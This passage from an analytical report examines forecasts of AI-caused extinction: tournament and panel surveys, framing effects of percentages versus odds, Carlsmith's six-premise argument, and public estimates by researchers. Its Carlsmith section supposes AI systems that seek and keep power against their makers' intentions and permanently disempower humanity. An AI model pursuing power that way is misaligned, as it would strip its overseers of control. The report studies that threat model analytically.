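For a reader who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress, each result favours the experts by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, from about 2 to 1 for QuALITY to nearly 4 to 1 for the Olympiad. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes that the results were independent. They all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to a single ratio than to the product.

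The two groups were almost equally accurate across all subjects. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for instance, where the experts made the larger errors. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual participant did worse than two simple formulas, which predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. Such questions also suit the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, and AI was the subject where that assumption failed.

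The institute sorted participants into four groups from least to most accurate, compared their long-run estimates of existential risk, and found that every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero. This does not support the idea that better forecasters are less worried, which the reciprocal scores had seemed to suggest.

It is only a weak test, though. The institute found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made very similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes by 2025 could not show which group had better judgement. Karger had predicted a muddled result for this reason. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

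Correcting the errors about AI progress would not bring the two groups' estimates together either. Based on the 2022 answers, a superforecaster who now felt sure of AGI by 2070 would put the chance of extinction at about 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few XPT participants whether they wanted to change their estimates, and most did not.

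### The monthly panel in 2026

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the highlights of the eighth round, from April and May 2026. The highlights show a change in expectations about AI itself, but they include no probability of extinction or catastrophe, so they can't show whether experts or superforecasters have become more worried since the XPT.

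The panel gave an 80% median probability that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that most members do agree before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. If the 20% chance that they do not is included, the experts' probability would reach 50% in the late 2050s, more than 20 years after the 2033 median from the safety leaders at the Summit.

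In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but they now expect it sooner than experts do. They also expect faster progress in software. They predicted that a model would complete tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while experts predicted 2030. The size of the change since 2022 is uncertain because the panels contain different people and the definitions differ. But if superforecasters still give lower estimates of extinction than experts do, the main reason must be that they expect people to manage the technology better or think humanity is harder to kill, since they no longer expect slower progress.

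Some of the forecasts already looked conservative before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast for the longest such task by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. The experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (comparable to agriculture), and 11% to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). Among members who answered both times, the average rating had risen since 2025 by 0.2 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. A high level means a large effect, whether good or bad. In a separate question, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts said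 AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

### Forecasting platforms

Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus combine probabilities that anyone can enter and update. Hadshar lists Metaculus estimates of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for AI-caused extinction. Both are higher than the XPT superforecasters' medians and lower than the AI experts'.

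*The extinction tournament* gives higher figures for Metaculus. Its estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. The two accounts may have used different questions or dates. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that year, but the XPT participants who were asked again over the same period mostly kept their old answers. Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk, which may explain why its estimates were higher and changed more.

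Some forecasters with excellent records give higher estimates than the XPT superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done very well in a large forecasting contest, and that all three put the risk from AI above the superforecasters' average. The reader acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that people who share a social circle may also share opinions about AI.

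Forecasting platforms have no good way to solve the problem that reciprocal scoring was meant to address. A user who cared only about points would forecast a 0% chance of extinction whatever the real risk, because they could benefit from the points only if humanity survived. The incentive to forecast too low is weaker for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, since most users would survive to receive their scores.

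## Experiments on question wording, answer format and persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates to compare the educated public's views with the tournament's forecasts. When it asked for a percentage, their median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When it later asked people from the same sample for odds, the median was 1 in 30 million.

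### Percentages and odds

The institute gave both results in its full 2023 report on the tournament:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Critics of extinction estimates often quote the factor of 750,000, which is for extinction from any cause. The factor for AI is slightly smaller.

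In the follow-up, people first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. Because the institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, either could have lowered the answers.

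The examples probably acted as anchors, numbers that pull people's answers towards them. Someone who has just read about the newborn president may decide that extinction is even less likely and write 1 in 30 million. But a percentage scale also has anchors, because it encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in one of its surveys of the US public, the most common answer for AI extinction by 2100 was about 1%, though the median was about 15%.

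The format may matter even without examples. People mostly see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where 5% is a small number, and long odds in connection with lotteries. A person who only wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might write 5% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". If so, they would need longer odds to express the same mild concern, which would lower their estimates. The format alone seems very unlikely to produce a 600,000-fold difference, so the examples probably caused most of it.

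A better experiment would vary the answer format and the example probabilities separately. Some people would give percentages after seeing examples of tiny probabilities, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others would give odds after seeing more ordinary ones, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. Readers of the institute's report proposed a similar test. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that, as far as she knew, researchers had observed the effect only once.

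### Whether to believe the lower number

The experiment shows that at least one of the two medians is a poor guide to the risk, but not which one. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris and the institute (2023) explain why such estimates are unstable. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once they are asked to think about them. Asking about extinction could therefore inflate the answers, particularly on a scale that makes 1% look like the minimum.

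There is also a reason to distrust very low numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. If the argument may be flawed, the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose someone has an argument that puts the risk of AI extinction at 1 in 30 million. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 100,000, or 300 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Defending 1 in 30 million for something as poorly understood as advanced AI would require extraordinary confidence in one's reasoning, which few of the graduates can have had. This doesn't justify the 2% figure,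 though, since someone less worried about the argument being wrong would end up far below it.

Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey. She argues that if thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought more about AI should give lower answers, because they would have come across other improbable events. In her data, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. But people can read about AI for years without comparing its risk with that of rare events such as lightning strikes, and those who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

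An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The raw forecasts support this for superforecasters. The platform also asked them for percentages, yet their highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest non-zero one. Many were evidently willing to enter tiny fractions of a percent. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave at least roughly 1 in 1,000, but nobody has tested whether they would answer differently if asked for odds.

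The effect on the public was so large that superforecasters could be "less affected" and still give much lower estimates when answering in odds. If answering in odds lowered their estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

The definition of extinction may cause a similar problem. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors requires the death of about 99.99994% of humanity. One reader of Morris's post suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. The reader suggested asking about a series of intermediate losses, so that forecasters would have to notice how many fewer survivors the threshold allows.

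The institute planned to test its methods in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities. It also considered asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. People find such comparisons easier, but the 1 in 30 million result suggests that the choice of comparison could strongly affect their answers.

### Dates for human-level AI

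AI researchers also respond to framing when they forecast dates. In every wave of the AI Impacts survey, they expected machines to outperform people at every *task* decades before every *occupation*:

| Wave | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the two forecasts surprising and do not know what causes it. The question about tasks also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the question about occupations did not. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and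 AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

The second framing effect is harder to explain away because the two versions of the question are logically equivalent. Half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimated the probability for each. Both methods give points on the same probability curve, so someone who expects a 50% chance after 17 years should give a little over 50% for a date 20 years away. In 2023, the answers from respondents given probabilities put a 50% chance of AI performing all tasks 17 years away, while the answers from those given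 dates put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2016, in every forecasting question and in their pilot studies.

The team averages the two versions, which is reasonable when neither is clearly better, but the published date then depends partly on how many people received each one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must fit a curve to each person's three answers and decide how to combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. In a third method, researchers estimated how far their own area had already progressed towards human-level performance. A simple projection of their answers reached that level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

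Answers to the extinction questions look far more stable, with a median of 5% or 10% for every version, but the versions differed much less. Grace's team changed the cause or the deadline but always asked for a percentage, and never showed respondents a list of rare events. The answers also cluster on round numbers, so the median can stay at exactly 5% even if many individual answers change. The results show that small changes in wording make little difference to the typical answer, but they don't show how a different format would affect it.

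In 2023, half the respondents who were asked how much priority AI safety research should get saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI systems. Their answers did not differ from those of the other half. The example contained no number that people could have used as a starting point for their answers.

### The dispute over the LEAP scenarios

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from LEAP, its monthly expert panel. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and make songs as good as a major label's,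 and household robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents could not choose anything slower, and Bouchard thought that presenting this scenario as the minimum would push their expectations up.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the question asked which scenario would be the "best matching" one, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He said that a single question can't be both short and complete, and that other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress. Some panel members had thought that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that respondents had given the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which suggested that they didn't consider the slow scenario hard to reach.

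Bouchard replied that nobody can measure a framing effect from one version of a question, just as a drug trial without a control group can't show whether the drug works. He is right, and Tereick clarified that he was not ruling out an effect. Tereick also agreed that the institute could have offered an option for progress slower than all three scenarios. But METR's three-hour result from May 2026 suggests that the software part of the scenario was a less extreme minimum than Bouchard thought. The robot part is more doubtful, since the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032.

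Bouchard's other, more damaging objection was that the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 but reported the answers as the probability of the scenario. A share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could be almost certain to win.

Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake or out of enthusiasm if it does not. The average share she should expect is

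0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 17%

The institute scored these answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average. Her best answer would therefore be 17%, even though she believes the probability is 10%. Few people would work this out during a long survey. One superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point, and by early December 2025 it had corrected both the report and its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to describe the 23% as a predicted share of the panel. Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel's future opinion, because researchers can score such a forecast, and said that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. The corrected description is accurate, but nobody can now find out which question each respondent thought they were answering. Murphy said the institute was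 running framing tests within LEAP and would publish the results.

### An audience before and after a talk

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, he spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

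These 89 began with a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards the mean was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer as before. The change depended strongly on how much people already knew:

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
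|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The "expert" result comes from only two people, but the overall pattern is consistent with the tournament, where months of debate among people with settled views changed few minds.

The answer format makes it hard to tell how high people's estimates were and how much they changed. People chose from seven bands, and the lowest, "under 5%", covered everything from impossible to 4.9%. The median answer before the event fell in the middle band, 40% to 60%, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip" and is a natural choice for anyone who is unsure. The median later moved up one band, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%, although the mean rose by only 6.4 points. A person whose estimate went from 59% to 61%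 would also have counted as moving by 20 points.

The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a different talk or none, so it could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice or of sitting in a sympathetic crowd. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after a talk about extinction. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would have been about 4.4 points. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so a replication by someone with no stake in the message would be useful.

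The study shows that many newcomers will revise their answer within about an hour. An estimate from someone who has barely thought about the subject may therefore depend on whom they heard last.

### Comparisons that survive a change of format

If a question's format multiplies everyone's estimate by the same unknown factor *f*, two groups with true beliefs *a* and *b* will report *fa* and *fb*, and the ratio between them will still be *a*/*b*. Comparing groups that answered an identical question is therefore safer than trusting either group's number. The college graduates' answers roughly fit this pattern across risks. Their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds, although both medians were more than half a million times lower in the odds format.

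The assumption can fail if one group responds more strongly to the format. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and AI experts' by a factor of 10,000, the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. That is slightly below the superforecasters' 1 in 260,000, although the experts' original estimate was about eight times higher. Nobody has tested how the format affects either group, so the experts' greater concern is credible, but the size of the gap is less so.

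Repeating a question over time also removes much of the effect of wording, but a trend deserves more confidence when it appears in both versions of the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier when the question was about all tasks and 48 years earlier when it was about all occupations, so researchers clearly had come to expect faster progress. Between 2016 and 2022, the two forecasts moved in opposite directions, with the date for all tasks one year earlier and the date for all occupations 28 years later.

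Surveys measure the absolute level of a small probability much less reliably. The public's estimate could be 2% or 1 in 30 million, and there is no good reason to treat either figure as what people really believe. The uncertainty is probably smaller for AI researchers, but no one has measured it. AI Impacts already assigns versions of its questions at random, so it could measure this by asking some respondents in its next survey for odds and giving half of them examples.

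## Estimates by named individuals and by language models

Survey respondents mostly gave a number without reasons, but a few individuals have published the reasoning behind their estimates. The most detailed example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. It splits one route to existential catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability.

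### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system whose objectives differ from what its makers intended could have a reason to acquire power and keep it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

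Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so they can be multiplied:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Final result if this premise is 10 points lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% or 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% or 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% or 6.4% |
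| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways (say, over $1 trillion of harm) | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% or 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% or 6.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% or 5.4% (at 100%) |

Changing the probability of one premise by ten percentage points makes little difference, but changes in the same direction compound. Raising each of the first five premises by ten points gives a risk of 12.0%, more than twice Carlsmith's estimate, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%.

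The first two premises seem more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. A reader who puts both at 95% gets a total of 8.9% without changing any opinion about how hard AI will be to control. Carlsmith announced in May 2022 that his estimate had risen above 10%. His note gives only the new total, so we can't tell which premises he had changed. Raising the third to 60% and the fifth to 55% would be enough to bring the total above 10%.

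The premises also help locate disagreements. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that they differed mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies. Nate Soares of MIRI got more than 77%. He thought catastrophe about 95% likely if the first two premises hold, while Carlsmith's figures imply about 10%, so more research on when powerful AI will arrive would do little to settle their disagreement. Soares expects institutions to respond so badly that they could fail to solve even a fairly easy technical problem.

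### Whether long chains give low answers

An early reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% estimate means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the reader like a lot of confidence.

One suspected cause is the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, so each extra step lowers the product whether or not doubt is justified. A cautious person who gives 75% to each of six steps ends up at 18%. To reach 50%, they would need to average 89% per step. The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but includes a separate claim that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are still in training.

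The same caution can produce a very high estimate if the question is reversed. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might fall into catastrophe. If reaching that state requires six things to go well, and a cautious person gives each a 75% chance, the chance of safety is about 18% and the chance of catastrophe about 82%.

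Which of these two framings is better depends on whether one success is enough to prevent catastrophe. In Carlsmith's chain, humanity avoids catastrophe if any premise is false. That is plausible if, for example, safe systems are about as easy to build as dangerous ones. But if a careful company succeeds and a careless one builds a dangerous system five years later, the first company's success has only delayed the danger. Carlsmith's estimate only covers the period up to 2070, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

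People also find it hard to assume the earlier premises when they judge the later ones. By the fifth step, they should be imagining a world where AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world instead may trust its institutions too much. But damage on that scale would also be a clear warning, and governments might respond far more forcefully than they do now.

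Another objection is that the chain omits other routes to disaster. Someone could deliberately use AI to destroy humanity, or AI systems could take power in a way that does not fit all six premises. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios outside the chain, and called this adjustment especially unprincipled. He did not try to estimate the risk from misuse or AI-assisted war.

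Replying to the first objection in the same discussion, he accepted that multi-step arguments carry this danger, but said that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true at once. He had added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms. He conceded that this does not help when the conclusion is true even though some of the premises are false. His reply defends the method well, but both objections suggest that 5% was too low as an estimate of all existential risk from AI, even for someone who accepted all his probabilities.

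### Public estimates in late 2026

Most public figures offer much less support for their numbers. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him within hours. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the probability at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

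Two articles changed Hubinger's 10% estimate when they repeated it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, correctly reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, but the article's summary applies the 10% to a future "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition. If it did, his overall estimate would be lower, because safeguards might arrive in time. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, moves the deadline from 2036 to 2030. The earlier date may come from Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

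A month later, Geoffrey Irving gave a much higher estimate. He had recently been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He says he isn't claiming precision. The number reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course.

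This table lists the main public positions. Where the outcome is "doom", the speaker may have meant extinction or something broader.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom | None given | None given | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Over 95% | Doom | None given | None given | Shendruk |
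| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | Doom | None given | None given | Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | None, but the next 2 to 10 years decide it | None given | Irving |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | None given | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom | None given | None given | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes extinction | None given | None given | Scribner |
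| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 2036 | None given | Zeteo |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Above 0% | Doom | None given | None given | Shendruk |

Hubinger's is the only estimate in the table with a clear outcome and deadline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei's upper figure of 25% is for things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could reasonably describe a disaster with billions of survivors.

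Other researchers supported Coxon without giving a number. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. The first claim is conditional, and "could" in the second is compatible with almost any probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, also quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though a reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 20%.

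Even the outcome being discussed can be unclear. Benthall (2026) takes the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from the researcher Samuel Marks and asks which outcomes could possibly be similarly bad. One possible answer is permanent enslavement, which Bostrom counted as a terminal harm, but the phrase doesn't specify which outcomes Marks had in mind.

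### Low estimates and refusals

Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. According to Scribner, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, regards any figure as a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Klainerman also gives no number, and he calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. Unlike most sceptics quoted in the press, he gives a detailed reason. He argues that existing systems get better at objectives that people set, while great scientific advances come from new concepts that no such objective describes. He compares self-sustaining AI improvement to creating a living cell from simple chemicals, where researchers can make many of the parts but cannot get them to keep one another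 going.

Klainerman mostly argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and Klainerman accepts that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks we associate with intelligence. Someone who shares Klainerman's doubts could lower the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 20%, which would still leave a risk of 1.6%.

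Much lower estimates are usually based on history. The essay *AI might kill everyone* gives its author's estimate as a few percent and mentions a philosopher who puts it at about 30%. A reader replied with 1 in 10 million for human extinction over the next ten years. The reader started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decade. Hubinger's estimate for the same length of time is at least a million times higher than the reader's. But the species record contains no case of a species building machines that could outthink it. The record would be good evidence about the coming decade only if AI had no special potential to cause extinction, which is the point in dispute.

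### How an outsider approached the question

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to form a view on AI risk as someone outside the field. Climate change had always worried him more, and part of him had resisted looking into AI because he feared that the arguments might convince him and that he would then have to act on them. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

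Gowers changed course after another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He accepted because he did not know how worried to be and thought the stakes justified finding out.

He sorts the debate into layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of first, the next contains the standard replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now places his old arguments in the bottom layer.

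Carlsmith's definitions offer a reply to Gowers's old argument, because they require only that a system make and carry out plans towards an objective, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will take its opponent's queen if that helps. A defender of Gowers's argument could answer that a chess program pursues one narrow goal within fixed rules, and that nobody has shown that planning across the whole world would emerge in the same way. That answer belongs to the next layer of the argument, and it is a much better reason for doubt than Gowers's original one.

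Gowers says he is too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position and only hopes to nudge people towards taking the problem seriously. His approach is sensible but has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. His essay became mainly a reaction to the book by Soares and Yudkowsky, so two of the most pessimistic people in the field guided him through the layers. Someone who started with Klainerman might stop at a different layer.

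His account also bears on the selection effects described in earlier sections, because other busy people may likewise avoid studying AI risk for fear of what they might conclude, rather than because they find the arguments weak. Katja Grace addressed such people in a 2023 talk, *Will AI end everything?*, by explaining how she reached her own estimate. The most common feedback was that the talk helped listeners think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others.

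### Public and private views

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, public estimates from AI companies are lower than what their staff believe. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and previously worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that his view was common among her peers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time key people still at the company publicly agreed.

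Hinton's statements show how one person's estimate can depend on its purpose. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he told an audience that he actually thought the existential threat was "more than 50%". The two figures could both be sincere, because only the first has a deadline and specifies extinction. He may also adjust the number he would give governments to allow for colleagues who disagree with him. Both statements were public, so they don't show that he speaks differently in private.

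Some critics suspect the opposite bias. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, responded to this kind of suspicion by saying that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He said he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival.

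The marketing theory fits Coxon badly, since he left the company and attacked it, but it is harder to rule out for executives. Thomas's offer is weaker evidence of his probability estimate than it seems, because someone who put the risk at 5% might make the same trade. The September 2026 posts are a poor sample of employees' views, because those who agreed with Coxon had an obvious reason to write, while those who thought the danger negligible could avoid an argument with their colleagues by keeping quiet.

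Nobody has measured the gap between private and public estimates at the leading companies. A survey could measure it by randomly assigning employees to answer either anonymously or under their own names. The result would support Coxon if the median anonymous estimate were higher than the median named one, and the critics if it were lower.

### Two statements without a number

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for reducing the danger of extinction from AI to be treated as a "global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in AI.

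People can agree with the statement's priorities while holding very different estimates of the probability of extinction. Gowers calculates that reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. A signatory who put the total risk at only 1% could still consider it worth a global effort. The statement therefore shows that leading researchers took extinction seriously, but it does not confirm 5%, 10% or any other estimate.

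It drew objections immediately. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks of technology have historically come from the people who control it. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in a letter titled *Existential Risk?*, expressed respect for the scientists who had signed but doubted that their fear was realistic.

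*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that automated AI research will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It doesn't mention extinction. The signatories include senior figures such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment.

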